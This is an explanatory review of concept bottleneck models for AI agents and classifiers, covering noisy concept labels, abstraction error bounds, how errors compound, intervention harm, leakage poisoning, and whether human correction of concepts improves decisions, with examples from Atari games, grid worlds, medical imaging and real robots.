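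In Pong, by contrast, the predictor got 65% of concept values wrong with only 1,000 labels, but the agent still earned 99% of the best reward. Pong's concepts can take up to 704 values each, and Ye and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong unless it matched exactly, so placing the ball one pixel off was an error. In CartPole, however, a squared error of 0.05 cut the reward to 77%, and 0.15 cut it to 28%. Small errors in speed probably matter more there because the pole is always close to falling.

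### Labels from AI models

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did best on the two grid worlds, even though it got 30% of its Door Key labels wrong, and 38% of those for "door open". In CartPole it estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle well from still frames, but not the two velocities, which require comparing several frames. In Boxing it had to give coordinates on a 160 by 210 pixel screen, and it was off by more than five pixels about 80% of the time. More labels didn't help the Boxing agent, which earned 34% of the best reward with 1,000 labels and 22% with 3,000.

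The Pong results show that an error rate is a poor guide to return. An agent whose predictor learned from the first 1,000 images, correctly labelled, had a concept error of 74% and earned 91% of the best reward. The agent with GPT-4o's labels had a slightly lower error, 71%, but earned only 13%. The predictor that learned from correct labels probably missed by a few pixels, so the paddle still went to roughly the right place, whereas GPT-4o's positions may have been far off.

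GPT-4o's failures are weak evidence about later models, and researchers have since changed both the models that supply such labels and how they use the labels. For example, *ConceptTree*, a July 2026 paper on robots that handle objects, uses GPT-5.1 to answer a yes/no question about each concept in each image, such as whether an object is in a given state or place. These answers are used only to build the training set, so the robot doesn't need the large model when it acts. Yes/no questions also avoid the pixel coordinates that GPT-4o handled badly.

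The quality of automatic labels still depends heavily on the subject. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared them with expert labels on three image datasets. For bird attributes, the best labeller had precision and recall above 90%, meaning that over 90% of its "yes" labels were right and it found over 90% of the attributes that were present. For celebrities' faces, the best figures were around 67%. For simple artificial scenes, they were barely above 30%, although those scenes look much easier to a person. The models compared were fairly small, because larger ones cost more to run on a whole dataset.

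Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combined expert labels with a vision-language model. The model represents each image as a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. These lists can capture similarity well even when the model labels individual images badly. Debole and colleagues therefore asked experts to label a few images and used a statistical method, a Gaussian process, to extend those labels to other images, with less confidence for less similar ones. The resulting concepts were more accurate than purely automatic ones even when experts labelled only 1% of the data. They tested this on classifiers, where the images don't change as the model improves. An agent would encounter new images as it improved, so it would presumably need some new expert labels in each round.

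Designers can also keep noisy labels out of the policy's decisions. In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to reproduce a vision-language model's concepts as a side task and rewarded it for exploring near the relevant objects. The policy didn't have to act through those concepts. It tolerated wrong labels and succeeded 80% of the time on a real robot arm. Without a concept bottleneck, though, a supervisor can't trace an action to a concept value or correct the action by changing that value.

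### What it costs to treat two situations alike

A strict bottleneck treats all situations with the same concept values as one group, and Raman and colleagues worked out how much return this can cost. They use the action value Q(s, a), which is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible from then on. The abstraction error ε is the largest difference in the value of the same action between two situations in the same group:

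ε = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|, over all actions a and all pairs with g(s) = g(s′)

A theorem from 2016 on grouping situations then limits the loss:

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

where V*(s) is the best possible return from situation s, V_c(s) is the return of the best policy that sees only the concepts, and γ is the discount factor.

Their example has four positions in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. At each step the agent collects a reward of 1 at position 1 or 3 and nothing at 2 or 4, then moves left, moves right or stays. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the agent can have only one concept.

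With the concept "even-numbered position", the agent can stay at odd positions and move at even ones. Starting from 1 or 3, it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From 2 or 4, it spends the first step moving and collects 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average return is 9.5, the highest any policy can achieve.

The concept "multiple of 3" is true only at position 3, so the agent must choose the same action at positions 1, 2 and 4. Staying would leave it stuck at 2 or 4 with no reward. The best shared action is to keep moving in one direction, such as right, until it reaches 3.

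- From 3, it stays and gets 10.
- From 2, it gets 0 and then reaches 3, for a return of 9.
- From 1, it collects 1, passes through 2 and reaches 3, for 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1.
- From 4, it passes through 1 and 2, for 0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 × 10 = 8.19.

The average is 9.07. The loss comes from position 1, where the agent should have stayed but had to leave because position 1 looks like positions 2 and 4.

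For the first concept, ε is zero, and the theorem correctly bounds the loss at zero. For the second, ε is 1.9, because staying is worth 10 at position 1 but only 8.1 at positions 2 and 4. The bound is 2 × 1.9 ÷ 0.01 = 380, although the largest actual loss is 0.9 and no policy in this world can achieve a return above 10.

The bound is loose even when ε is small. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it allows a loss of 20, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 10. For such rewards, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05, or below 0.005 if γ = 0.99. Raman and colleagues note that the squared term is standard in this branch of theory and hard to improve. The bound is more useful as a reason to look for lists with a small ε than as a guarantee about a particular agent.

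Their algorithm starts from a trained policy without concepts, estimates the action values, and automatically picks a fixed number of concepts from a larger bank so that situations in the same group differ as little as possible. It also tries to separate at least 75% of the pairs of situations that need different actions. In a grid world with a key and a door, it consistently chose concepts for the direction the agent faces, which two simpler selection methods missed.

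Raman and colleagues prove that the full version of the algorithm finds the list with the smallest possible ε. In their experiments, they dropped one of the constraints the proof requires, because the algorithm performed better without it, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

### Rare errors in bad places

So far we have assumed that the concept values are correct. An error puts a situation in the wrong group, and Raman and colleagues prove that a few such errors can be as bad as having no concepts at all. Suppose we take the two situations whose action values differ most and, in one of them, flip every concept that distinguishes it from the other. The policy then receives the same concept values for both, so ε is as large as it can be. Yet each concept is wrong in at most one situation, so in a world of 10,000 situations every predictor would still be at least 99.99% accurate.

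This lemma is about ε, so it doesn't prove that the return falls. The agent might never visit the misread situation, or the shared action might suit both situations. The lemma also assumes an adversary who chooses where the errors go, and ordinary training has no such adversary. But in some tasks every successful episode passes through the same situation, and an error there has the same effect as one placed by an adversary.

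In Door Key, for example, suppose a successful episode takes 20 steps, and the predictor misreads the closed door as open only in the one image where the agent faces it with the key in hand. On test images from successful episodes, the "door open" concept is then right 95% of the time. In use, the agent reaches the door after ten steps and pushes against it until time runs out. If the limit is 200 steps, the predictor is wrong in 190 of them, so its accuracy is 5% and the return is zero. Accuracy falls because the error keeps the agent at the door, where it sees the misread image far more often than it appears in the test set.

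### Many concepts at once

Small error rates add up quickly over many concepts. If ten predictors are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so four images in ten contain at least one error. Time has the same effect. A single predictor at 95% has only a 36% chance of getting 20 independent readings right in a row.

Yet models with many concepts often work well. The bird classifiers of Koh and colleagues got about 3% of their 112 attributes wrong. If those errors were independent, only about 3% of birds would have all 112 attributes right. The models still identified 76% to 80% of birds correctly, so they must often have named the right bird despite attribute errors.

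Concept errors can have little effect for several reasons. The concept may be irrelevant at that moment, like the position of a key the agent has already picked up. The error may be too small to matter, as in Pong. Or several concepts may carry the same distinction, so the others outweigh a single wrong value.

Raman and colleagues calculate the last effect in a second version of their algorithm, for imperfect predictors. Suppose two situations differ in one concept, and the predictor for it has accuracy δ. The predictions still differ if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

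δ² + (1 − δ)²

If two situations differ in one concept and concept accuracy is δ = 0.95, the policy tells them apart with probability 0.905, so it confuses them almost 10% of the time. If they differ in three concepts and the errors are independent, it confuses them only about 0.09% of the time, because all three concepts must fail to separate them. Redundant concepts therefore make such confusion less likely, though they also give people a longer list to read.

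All these figures assume independent errors, but real errors often have a common cause, such as glare that hides half the scene. Average accuracy doesn't show how often errors coincide. If ten predictors are each 95% accurate, 95% of images have a fully correct list when all ten fail on the same images, but only 50% do when no two fail on the same image. Shared errors aren't necessarily safer, because every concept is wrong on the affected images and redundancy can't help.

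### Accuracy and return in experiments

For each task, Raman and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 to measure the effects of merged situations and wrong values. In CartPole, 100 means keeping the pole up for all 500 steps.

With three concepts and 95% accuracy, the CartPole agent scored 77, or about 385 steps. At 85% accuracy, it never scored above 43, even with more concepts. Agents with only two concepts never scored above 38 at any accuracy, because two yes/no values can distinguish at most four groups of situations. In the key-and-door grid world, agents with 95% accurate concepts reached 93, but the same accuracy wasn't enough for good performance in Pong or a glucose control task. The accuracy an agent needs therefore depends on the task.

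The glucose task uses a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, although Raman and colleagues describe it as a real-world healthcare environment. The agent chooses an insulin dose every five simulated minutes, and its concepts are thresholds on six numbers, such as the current glucose level and its recent trend. The simulator supplies these numbers directly. A real system would have to deal with faulty sensors and unrecorded meals, so the result is not evidence that the agent would be safe for patients.

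In Pong, the agent did poorly with the algorithm's chosen concepts when it received their true values, but did well when it received predicted values. Raman and colleagues think these concepts made better use of the predictors' uncertainty. Leakage would also explain this result, since the predictors passed raw, unrounded scores to the head. The theory assumes yes/no values, so it doesn't strictly describe these agents.

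The choice of concepts also affected how much corrections helped. Raman and colleagues corrected a random half of each agent's concepts, then compared agents using their algorithm's concept lists with agents using lists from simpler methods. Agents with the algorithm's lists earned 40% more reward than those with the best alternative in CartPole, 87% more in the grid world, 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing. These figures compare corrected agents with each other, and the gain from correction itself was smaller where they reported it. In CartPole, correcting half the concepts raised the reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. In the other three games, they had cut training short so that there would be concept errors to correct.

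They also prove that the better of two concept lists stays better under correction, but the proof assumes that improving accuracy never changes which list is better. This assumption holds if errors are independent across concepts, but may not hold if one list contains concepts whose errors tend to occur together.

### Errors that repeat over time

An agent that reads the same concept many times can't average out its errors if those errors are correlated. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a mining robot. A reward machine is a diagram of a task's stages, with named events that lead from one stage to the next. The robot has to dig up gold and then take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, which is worthless.

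Suppose the robot gives a patch of ground a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as an independent chance, its belief that it has found gold after k digs is

1 − 0.7ᵏ

This estimate is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. But digging again doesn't change whether the patch contains gold, so the true probability stays at 30%. In the experiments, robots that updated their beliefs in this way dug repeatedly in the same place and became surer each time. Robots that took each yes/no reading at face value instead dug at a patch of pyrite that they had rated as 60% likely to be gold. They recorded the gold as found and went straight to the depot, so one wrong reading left them in the wrong stage for the rest of the episode.

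The same two faults appeared in larger tasks. A cleaning agent stayed in the hallway without entering the kitchen, while its estimate of the likelihood that the chores were done slowly rose. A driving agent with only a forward-facing camera often reversed through an intersection. It couldn't see the red light while reversing, so it didn't detect that it was running the light.

Li and colleagues fixed this by training a network to estimate the current stage from the agent's whole history, so that it could learn which readings were linked. In all four tasks, agents using this network did almost as well as agents with perfect readings. The network needs training data labeled with the true stage of the task and must be retrained for each new task.

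In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) removed some of that work by having the agent learn the diagram from unreliable event readings, giving more weight to histories it is more certain of. The agent tracks the probability of being at each stage and learns a new diagram when the current one no longer fits what happened. It performed about as well as agents with hand-made diagrams, and better than a network that had to remember its history without a diagram.

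Most of the policies described so far read their concepts from the latest frame or the last few, so they have no such memory.

### Predictors that may decline to answer

A predictor can also abstain when it is uncertain. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) applies this to medical image diagnosis. The system queries one concept at a time, and the predictor outputs "yes", "no" or nothing. The predictor runs its network several times with random parts switched off and abstains if the results vary too much.

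ReCAP chooses each question by how well the possible answers would separate cases with different diagnoses, taking into account that the predictor may abstain. It stops asking questions when little doubt about the diagnosis remains. Then it removes from the explanation any concept the diagnosis doesn't need.

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues counted how often a correct diagnosis rested on at least one wrong concept, making its explanation partly false. Across five sets of images, including skin lesions, knee x-rays and blood cells, this happened in 27.1% of correct diagnoses for the best earlier method and 9.6% for ReCAP. Diagnostic accuracy, which does not count these concept errors, rose slightly from 83.8% to 85.8%.

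Much of ReCAP's improvement comes from using fewer concepts, 2.0 on average against 4.7. If independent predictors are each right 95% of the time, two are both right 90% of the time and five are all right 77% of the time. In a simulation where every concept had the same error rate and errors within an image were correlated, all the methods were equally reliable when they used the same number of concepts. On blood cells, however, ReCAP stayed above 90% reliability with anything from two to ten concepts while the other methods generally declined, so it was also choosing more reliable concepts there.

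Removing concepts at the end leaves an explanation that supports the diagnosis but doesn't fully record how the system reached it. A wrong reading can influence which question the system asks next and then disappear from the explanation because the final diagnosis no longer depends on it.

Abstention also catches only the errors that the predictor is unsure about. Two earlier methods that accounted for uncertainty were less reliable on average than one that did not. ReCAP's explanations were free of wrong concepts for 96% of blood cell images but only 73% of breast ultrasounds.

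Abstaining is easier in diagnosis than in control. A diagnostic image doesn't change while the system examines it, and the system can skip an unclear finding and check another. A car that can't determine whether a pedestrian is ahead still has to act, even if only by slowing down, and its designers would have to train the decision head to choose sensible actions when a concept's value is missing.

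## Whether correcting a concept corrects the decision

Suppose a panel has two switches, and its light is on when exactly one of them is up. This rule is exclusive or, written c₁ XOR c₂. A model predicts each switch's position from a photograph and then works out whether the light is on. The first switch is up and the second is down, but the model has the positions reversed. It still correctly answers "on". If a supervisor corrects only the first switch, the model then has both as up and answers "off". This correction makes the answer wrong, even though nothing leaks and the decision head applies the right rule.

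How much this matters depends on whether the errors coincide. If each reading is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the model answers wrongly 18% of the time. Correcting the first switch's reading in every photograph reduces that to 10%, and correcting both readings reduces it to zero. But if the errors arise because 10% of the photographs are upside down, both readings are wrong in the same photographs. The model then makes no mistakes until someone corrects only the first reading, which makes 10% of its answers wrong. Agents often rely on comparisons like this one. If a knocked camera shifts the agent's column and the key's column by the same amount, the agent still walks towards the key until someone corrects only one of the two positions.

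The other failure needs a residual channel. Suppose an unnamed unit in a driving policy records whether the "pedestrian ahead" reading is wrong, and the head reverses the reading whenever it is, so the car always brakes correctly. A supervisor sees "pedestrian ahead: no" when there is a pedestrian and changes it to "yes". The unnamed unit still signals an error, so the head reverses the corrected value and the car drives on. Setting the concept to its true value therefore causes a mistake whenever the reading was wrong, and changes nothing when it was already right.

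A network that could detect its own errors this well would normally correct the reading instead, because that lowers the concept loss. In a weaker, more plausible version, the unnamed units encode a separate estimate about the pedestrian, and the head has learned to combine it with the sometimes incorrect reading.

### Intervention harm and its theorem

Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

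η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average task loss when S holds its true values in every input, and R_∅ is the loss with no corrections. The correction is harmful if η(S) is positive. With the upside-down photographs, and the share of wrong answers as the loss, correcting one switch has a harm of 0.10 and correcting both has a harm of zero. Because η is an average, a safe correction can still damage single cases. With independent errors, correcting the first switch has a harm of −0.08, yet it breaks the answer in the 1% of photographs where both readings were wrong.

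Espinosa Zarlenga proposed sufficiency and localisation as the conditions for benign leakage. Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm can still be arbitrarily large when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by an arbitrarily small amount.

A greenhouse gives a concrete version of the example in their proof. A watering system should give a plant 1 litre if the soil is dry, plus 10 litres if the heating is on. "Soil dry" is a named concept, and the heating isn't on the list. Each is true half the time, independently of the other, and the predictor misreads the soil 1% of the time. The residual is a single unit that records whether the soil reading and the heating differ:

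Z = Ĉ XOR U

where Ĉ is the predicted soil value and U is the heating. The head works out the heating by comparing Z with whatever soil value c it receives, and it outputs this many litres:

c + 10 × (c XOR Z)

Suppose the soil is dry and the heating is off, but the predictor outputs "not dry". Ĉ and U are both 0, so Z is 0, and the system gives no water instead of 1 litre. A supervisor corrects the soil value to 1. Z stays at 0, so the head now infers that the heating is on and gives 11 litres. The correction increases the error from 1 litre to 10. Across all cases, correcting the soil value raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1.

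If the error rate is p and there are b litres for the heating instead of 10, the harm is (b² − 1)p. Localisation holds because the named unit adds one bit to what the residual supplies, just as the true concept should. Sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits when p is 1%, and by less as p shrinks. Increasing b can still make the harm arbitrarily large.

The proof depends on measuring squared error. The watering system is wrong in the same 1% of cases before and after the correction, so the correction makes its mistakes bigger but no more frequent. The two conditions therefore have a gap, because they count missing bits without considering how serious a mistake is. This matters for control, where some wrong actions are far worse than others. In the pedestrian example, by contrast, correcting the concept produces wrong actions where there had been none, even though the example meets both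 conditions exactly if half the situations contain a pedestrian and the errors are random.

Espinosa Zarlenga's intervention loss, L_int, would penalise both of these models because it measures the error once every concept is correct. It has no direct effect on partial corrections.

### A penalty on harmful steps

To measure partial harm, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid bird classifiers with 32 unnamed units each. They used 80 lists of 50 attributes, some far more informative about the species than others. They corrected each model's 50 attributes one at a time, in 512 random orders.

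Without L_int, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, the same corrections lowered it by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction sequences still passed through a point where the model performed worse than with no corrections.

Their remedy adds another term to the training loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S and i) − ℓ(S))

Here ℓ(S) is the loss on one image after correcting the concepts in S, and ℓ(S and i) is the loss after also correcting concept i. During training, the program corrects a random selection of concepts, measures the loss, then corrects one more and measures it again. The penalty is the rise in the loss, or zero if the loss falls. On the misread switches, correcting the first switch would incur a penalty and correcting the second would not. The penalty trains only the head and the unnamed units, because if it also changed the concept predictions,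 the model could lower it by making them less accurate.

Adding the penalty cut the share of sequences with a harmful point from 91.2% to 51.4%. The largest rise in loss during a sequence, averaged over the models, fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections barely changed, from 78.21% to 78.11%.

The 91.2% figure makes the harm seem worse than it is, because Verghese and colleagues counted a sequence as harmful if the average loss ever rose by more than a hundred-millionth. A rise of 0.0054 means that the model's probability for the right species falls by about half a percent, in relative terms, on a typical image. Harm was common in these models but small on average, though an average over more than 2,000 photographs can hide large effects on individual images.

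Correction also helped little. With L_int alone, a supervisor who checked all 50 attributes would have lowered the loss by just 0.0019, so these models' answers seem to come mostly from their unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird hybrid responded much more strongly to corrections. One likely reason is that Verghese and colleagues used attribute labels for each photograph, which are noisier than labels shared by a whole species.

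Experiments on artificial data varied how much the answer depended on concepts missing from the list. As this dependence increased, full correction did more harm and more correction sequences were harmful, but the worst harm from partial correction didn't grow. Without either the L_int or the L_mono loss, 84% of sequences were harmful. L_mono alone did less than L_int to prevent harm from full correction, so the paper recommends using both.

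The penalty also trains the model on random sequences, whereas a supervisor will choose what to correct. Some random sequences create impossible descriptions, such as the closed door with a clear way through it. A model may perform badly on those descriptions but never receive them in use.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* takes a different approach, in which correcting one concept also updates the others and the residual. Using a short list of bird attributes, the model identified over 90% of birds once every attribute was correct. But spreading a correction can introduce errors. On animal photographs, the first few corrections slightly lowered the average quality of the concept predictions before later ones raised it again.

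### Choosing which concept to correct

Checking a concept takes time, so the order of the checks matters. The 2023 paper *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compared several ways of choosing the order. With 112 bird attributes, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when the most uncertain predictions, those closest to 0.5, were corrected first. Another method estimates how much the answer would change if a concept turned out to be true or false, and weights each change by the predicted probability of that outcome. This method did best on photographs of skin disease, by a smaller margin. Sharing a pool of corrections across a batch of images also worked better than allowing every image the same number, because some images need more corrections than others.

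The same researchers found a problem with how benchmarks define a "correct" value. When a bird's wing is hidden, annotators can't tell its colour, but they commonly record "no" for "black wing". The researchers applied such corrections to images whose concepts the model had all predicted correctly. The corrections should have had no effect, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A supervisor therefore needs a way to leave a value unchanged when the feature isn't visible, instead of recording "no".

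The second problem comes from giving every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones. A model trained on the shared labels may identify a white-bellied tern correctly only if someone wrongly sets its underparts to "black". In that case, a supervisor who reports what the photograph shows will get worse results than those measured on the benchmark.

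Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built artificial tasks in which they knew every concept and the true rule, so that they could separate faults in the models from faults in the labels. In one task, a model sorts drawings of robots into two fictional types, Glorps and Drents, by their body parts. A score called responsiveness determines which parts to check. It is the probability that checking them will change the answer. If the predictor gives "has knees" a 30% probability and the answer would change only if the robot has knees, the score is 0.3. The researchers corrected a robot's concepts only when the score exceeded 0.2.

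The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

| Concepts | Who corrects | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Those in the true rule | Expert, 80% right | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Those in the true rule | AI model, about 80% right | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
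| Annotators' list | Always right | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Annotators' list, labelled automatically | Always right | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |

With a perfect corrector, one well-chosen correction gave almost all of the benefit. With a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time, one correction helped, but further corrections undid part of the gain, presumably because the model was more accurate than the expert on the other parts.

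The AI model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google released in 2025. It was about as accurate as the expert overall but much less useful. Its mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it did no better than chance and where the predictor most often needed correction. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the AI model became the more useful one. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a corrector's value, which depends on being right where the predictor is wrong.

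Correcting the concepts on a list cannot add one that is missing. The annotators' list included only the six specific types of feet in the training sample, and 40% of the test robots had feet of other types. Even with every listed concept correct, the model decided correctly for 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

In the last row of the table, correcting the concepts to their true values made the model much worse. Its training labels came from CLIP, a network that scores how well a phrase matches an image. To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own predictions, rounded to yes or no. No concept's yes-or-no answer changed, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the head must have been relying on the decimals. The same thing happened on photographs of 25 bird species, although they ran that test only once. Correcting all the concepts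 there raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% when people had labelled them, but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% when CLIP had.

Correcting a concept can also have little effect. One design replaces a corrected concept with a learned list of numbers for "present" or "absent", and it trains these lists to match its concept detector. If the detector can't recognise knees, the two lists come out nearly identical, so marking a robot's knees as "present" changes almost nothing.

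Well-meant rules can also take away control. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a designer who sees knees on both types of robot and adds a rule that stops the head from using them as evidence for Drents. The rule reduced the weight on knees to zero. Because the model's knee readings were useless, this made it more accurate before corrections, so a designer who checked only that accuracy would have kept the rule. But full correction then improved accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model, because knees most needed correcting.

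### When checking costs more than it saves

Skirzyński and colleagues also measured whether corrections are worth the effort. In their second task, a model decides whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid from 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It has to be right on 99% of the grids it decides and passes the rest to a person, who can check single concepts instead of the whole grid. The measure is

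work saved = share of grids the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks

| Images | Concepts checked per deferred grid | Grids decided | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | None | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Clear | Up to 3 | 84.0% | 81.9% |
| Clear | All | 88.5% | 74.5% |
| Blurred | None | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Blurred | Up to 3 | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| Blurred | All | 88.5% | 66.6% |

Checks were more useful on blurred images, where the model made more concept errors. On clear images, the effort of checking everything seemed to outweigh the benefit, though results varied too much between training runs to be sure. An ordinary network held to the same standard decided fewer than 5% of the grids on either kind of image, which strongly favors the concept-based design.

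Even after someone had checked all 27 concepts, 42% of the clear grids that the model had deferred stayed undecided. The model had learned its rule imperfectly from examples. Given the true concept values for a grid that broke two of the constraints, the head still gave the grid an 89% chance of being valid. The fault was in the rule, as with the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle, so correcting the inputs couldn't fix it.

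### Leakage poisoning

People are most likely to correct a model when its input is unlike its training data, because its predictions fail then. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found with noisy photographs that leaky models also respond worst to correction on such inputs, because distorted information from the image remains after the correction. They named this problem leakage poisoning. When they plotted the representations inside a concept embedding model, clean and noisy images formed separate groups, which stayed separate after full correction.

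The researchers propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a supervisor supplies the true values of some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only those values. For example, if a supervisor states a bird's wing colour and leg colour, and the model then does worse than someone who knows only those two facts, the information it takes from the photograph is making its predictions less accurate.

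The researchers tested this by turning scattered pixels black or white. Before any corrections, altering 5% of pixels reduced a concept embedding model's accuracy on a short list of bird attributes from 74% to 24%. The accuracy of their own model, MixCEM, fell from about 75% to 30%. Of the designs that make up for missing concepts by letting extra information through, only MixCEM usually met the minimum standard as concepts were corrected. The researchers saw similar gains with blurred, shrunken and rotated images.

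MixCEM reduces its extra, image-dependent information about a concept when its prediction of that concept is uncertain. It also learns fixed representations of "present" and "absent" for each concept, and part of its training loss measures how well it performs the task from those alone, given the true concept values. Training randomly removes the image-dependent information, so the head learns to predict without it.

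If noise makes a concept unrecognisable even to the expert, nobody can correct it, and the distorted information may get through. When the concept list is incomplete, correcting every concept doesn't always restore the accuracy that the model has on clean images, because an unreliable image may lose information that the concepts don't cover. A strict bottleneck never had that information, so correction fully restores its accuracy, but to a lower level.

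### Robots playing tag

Zabounidis and colleagues tested corrections under another kind of distribution shift, moving a policy from a simulator to real robots. Two defending robots guard a goal against two attackers in a play area six feet square. A robot can tag a nearby opponent in front of it, which takes that opponent out of play. The defenders win if they tag both attackers or if time runs out. Only the defenders learned. The attackers swept left, swept right or moved at random.

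The policies received each robot's position, velocity and orientation, and whether it had been tagged, as numbers instead of images. After training for 10 million steps in simulation, they controlled the two defenders in a game between four small wheeled robots, with no further training. A camera-based motion capture system supplied the measurements. The real robots moved and turned more slowly than the simulated ones, and a tagged robot had to drive out of the area instead of vanishing as it did in simulation.

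The strict model had all five concepts: whether an opponent was within tagging range, the attackers' strategy, which attacker to target, and each attacker's orientation and position relative to the defender. The model with a residual channel had only the first three concepts, plus 23 unnamed units. At every step, an algorithm replaced any wrong concept value with the true one. The table gives the defenders' win rates.

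| Model | Simulation | Simulation, corrected | Real robots | Real robots, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| With residual channel | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| No concepts | 0.19 | – | 0.35 | – |

In simulation, the strict model's concepts were mostly right, and correcting them made almost no difference. On the real robots, it chose the wrong target 92% of the time, up from 20% in simulation, and misjudged the attackers' strategy 53% of the time, up from 7%. Its head still worked when given the true values, so the move to real robots had mainly made the concept predictor less accurate. Correcting the concepts made up for those errors almost completely, raising the model's wins from 5 to 19 in 20 episodes, which is far too large a rise to be due to chance. This is the best evidence in the field that correcting concepts can rescue a policy.

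Without corrections, both concept models did worse on the real robots than the model without concepts. That model had learned to drive in circles while tagging constantly, whatever its opponents did. This routine was weak in simulation, but the move to real robots didn't disrupt it.

The fall from 0.10 to 0.00 is weak evidence that residual channels make correction ineffective, since it is only a change from two wins in 20 episodes to none. The comparison is also unequal, because the residual model had no named values for orientation and position, so nobody could correct them. The strict model's results with only some of its concepts corrected show how much that mattered.

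| Concepts corrected in the strict model | Win rate on real robots |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Range, strategy and target | 0.20 |
| Orientation and position | 0.80 |
| All except strategy | 0.60 |
| All five | 0.95 |

Correcting only range, strategy and target didn't improve the strict model either. Wrong positions were enough to ruin both models' performance, whether they reached the head through named or unnamed units. The strict model's advantage was that it had named units for position, which the algorithm could correct.

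The table also suggests that correcting more concepts may sometimes do harm. The win rate was 0.80 with orientation and position corrected, but 0.60 when range and target were corrected as well. Zabounidis and colleagues report that the two extra corrections made the model's predictions of strategy less accurate. They also think that robots with only orientation and position corrected collided more, which made opponents easier to tag. But the difference is only 16 wins versus 12, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

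The study ran 20 real episodes per setting and based its simulated win rates on only two training runs. Its corrections were always right and came at every step, which no person could match. Motion capture supplied both the policy's observations and the positions used to compute the corrections, so for orientation and position, the algorithm that made the corrections had little or no information that the predictor lacked. Engineers who had such an algorithm could use it in place of the predictor. Corrections are most useful when the supervisor has information that the predictor doesn't.

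Zabounidis and colleagues also forced single concepts in the strict model to fixed values in simulation, and its behaviour changed roughly as a person would expect from the concepts' names. When they set the attackers' strategy to "left", the defenders moved to that side to intercept. Setting "within range" to true made the defenders try to tag far more often, and giving both defenders the same target lowered their win rate.

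### When the next observation depends on the correction

A classifier's test images stay the same whatever a supervisor corrects, but an agent's observations don't. The natural equivalent of intervention harm for a policy is

η(S) = J(∅) − J(S)

where J(S) is the expected return when a supervisor corrects the concepts in S at every step, and J(∅) is the return with no corrections. Each term covers the situations that the agent reaches under those corrections. Nobody can calculate the difference from a fixed set of recorded observations, because the corrected agent may go to places that the uncorrected one never reached. Someone has to run the agent again.

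This dependence can make a single correction very valuable, whereas a single correction to a classifier affects only the image being classified. The Door Key agent keeps pushing against the closed door because it misreads two values. If a supervisor corrects those values once, the agent toggles the door open and never sees the misread image again. With a limit of 200 steps, that one correction could raise the agent's reward from zero to about 0.9.

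A correction can also improve the next action but lower the return, by leading the agent to states where its predictor is less accurate. The worse strategy predictions in the tag game may be an example, since defenders that pursue different targets create different scenes. Other corrections come too late. Telling a car about a pedestrian when it can no longer stop in time corrects the concept but can't change the outcome.

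Memory also complicates correction. The tag policies remembered earlier observations through a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. That layer came before the concepts, so a corrected value affected the current action but never entered the memory. If an agent keeps a record of its progress, a mistake could persist there even after the concept is corrected. The mining robot that mistook pyrite for gold had already recorded the gold as found, so the supervisor would presumably have had to correct that record, rather than the robot's reading of the ground, to stop it from driving to the depot.

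Tests that hold a concept at one value for a whole episode provide little evidence about whether correcting it would improve decisions. In a multi-agent combat game, *Escaping Local Views* (2026) fixed single learned concepts at 0 or 1. A policy that had won every game then won between 0% and 70% of the ten games played in each setting. The policy clearly depended on those concepts, but a constant value is likely to be wrong for much of a game, so the result doesn't show whether true values would have helped.

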